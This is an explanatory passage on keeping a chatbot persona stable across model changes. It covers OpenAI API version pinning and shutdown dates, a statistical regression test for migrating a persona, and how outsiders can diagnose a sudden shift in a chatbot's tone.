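Operators can delay a change of model by pinning a version, which means requesting a model with a fixed date in its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A general name can switch to a different model without any change in the operator's code. For example, OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" to a newer model on 7 October 2026, the day GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends the GPT-6 models rather than "chat-latest" for products in regular use. The February and May updates in the table of tone changes reached the API as well as ChatGPT.

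Pinning works only until the provider shuts the version down. OpenAI has announced these dates for its API:

| Model | Notice given | Shutdown | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

Going by the dates in their names, the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 versions will each have lasted about 16 months when they shut down, and the older of the two remaining GPT-4o versions about 29 months. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but GPT-4o's users got three months. Specialized variants get at least three months, and preview models may get only two weeks. Larkfield's software could check the shutdown date that OpenAI now attaches to each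 model in the API. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep a model longer.

A fine-tuned model shuts down with the model it came from, so fine-tuning doesn't avoid the deadline. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and the last eligible customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. A company that trained its persona into GPT-4o therefore can't count on training it into a successor the same way. By contrast, an operator can take persona text to any model and test it there.

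OpenAI generally advises developers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The company scheduled two of its own tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026. One was Evals, a tool for testing models, and OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, a separate testing tool, in its place. The other stored reusable prompts, and operators who kept persona text there had to move it into their own code. The move at least puts the text under the operator's version control, so an engineer can see who changed a line and when.

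### A regression test for a persona

A regression test repeats a fixed set of checks after a change to see whether the change broke anything. Larkfield's test, described earlier, checked an edited prompt on the same model. To test a migration, Larkfield would run the unchanged prompt on the new model.

Larkfield could collect 200 customer messages to test the migration. Most would be ordinary questions about invoices. The rest would cover cases where tone is likely to go wrong, such as messages that use slang or ask for it, questions that come after twenty rounds of conversation, and messages from people in distress. In the long conversations, each model should write its own earlier replies. If the new model starts from a history that the old one wrote, it may imitate the old voice, which would make the migration look safer than it is.

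To score the replies, Larkfield can again use code to check the simple rules. It can also use a judge model to rate formality if it keeps the same version of the judge for both sets of replies and has people check a sample. If it upgraded the judge along with the assistant, it couldn't tell which of them had caused a difference in the scores.

Each model answers every probe five times, which gives 1,000 replies per model. The five replies to one probe resemble each other, so treating all 1,000 as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. Larkfield should instead subtract the old model's failure rate from the new model's for each probe, then average the differences.

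**Pass threshold.** Suppose Larkfield will accept a failure rate up to 2 percentage points higher than before. The new model passes if

$$\bar d+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}<2$$

where d̄ is the average difference in percentage points, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of probes. The second term allows for chance, so that a model passes only if the data make a larger increase unlikely. If d̄ is 0.5 and s is 15, the left side comes to about 2.2 with 200 probes, and the model fails. With 400 probes and the same results it would come to about 1.7, and the model would pass. Failing can therefore mean that Larkfield needs more data rather than a new prompt.

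The new model can still fail seriously on a probe even when the average looks good. Larkfield could add a rule that a person reads every probe on which the old model succeeded five times out of five and the new one at most once. If the new model's true success rate on a probe is still 90 per cent, it has only about a 0.05 per cent chance of doing that badly, so the rule would rarely raise a false alarm. The messages about distress need a separate standard, since the chatbot should set aside its usual persona when answering them.

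If the model fails and Larkfield rewrites the prompt, the final check should use new probes, since the rewritten prompt may suit only the old ones. A trial with a few real customers is a sensible last step, but their ratings shouldn't outweigh the other results. OpenAI let users' ratings outweigh other results in April 2025. Repeating the test every month on the pinned version would also show Larkfield how much the scores vary when it has changed nothing.

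### What outsiders can infer from a sudden change of tone

A user who finds ChatGPT suddenly curt can rule out some causes. If the change appears in new conversations with memory and personalization turned off, it isn't persona drift, which happens within a conversation. If many people report the same change on the same day, a change by the provider is more likely, although people who have read complaints also start to notice what the complaints describe. The best evidence would be replies saved before the change, ideally several to each of a few standard questions, because one old reply and one new one could differ by chance.

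A real change in a chatbot's behavior can have many causes. The provider may have edited the system prompt, updated the model without renaming it, moved the user's plan to another model, or changed how long the model reasons. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2 and didn't restore it until 4 February. A different model may also answer part of a conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that sends messages showing acute distress to a model better suited to them, so a chatbot's manner could change just as the user becomes upset.

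Outsiders can use a pinned model in the API as a partial control. If its replies to the standard questions stay the same while the app's replies change, the app has probably changed either what it adds or which model it calls. To tell which, an outsider would need to run both versions of the app's prompt on the same model through the API and see whether the tone changes with the prompt. Published prompts make this possible in some cases, but the model behind an app may differ from others with the same name, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a published prompt may be incomplete, as in the July incident.

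Asking the chatbot what has changed is much less useful, because it has no record of yesterday's prompt and can make up an answer about today's. The speed of a fix is a weak clue to whether the company changed the prompt or the model. A company can replace a system prompt within hours, while restoring GPT-4o's earlier version took OpenAI about a day. But OpenAI changed the prompt and restored the earlier model within two days, so a user who saw only the improvement couldn't have told which change caused it.
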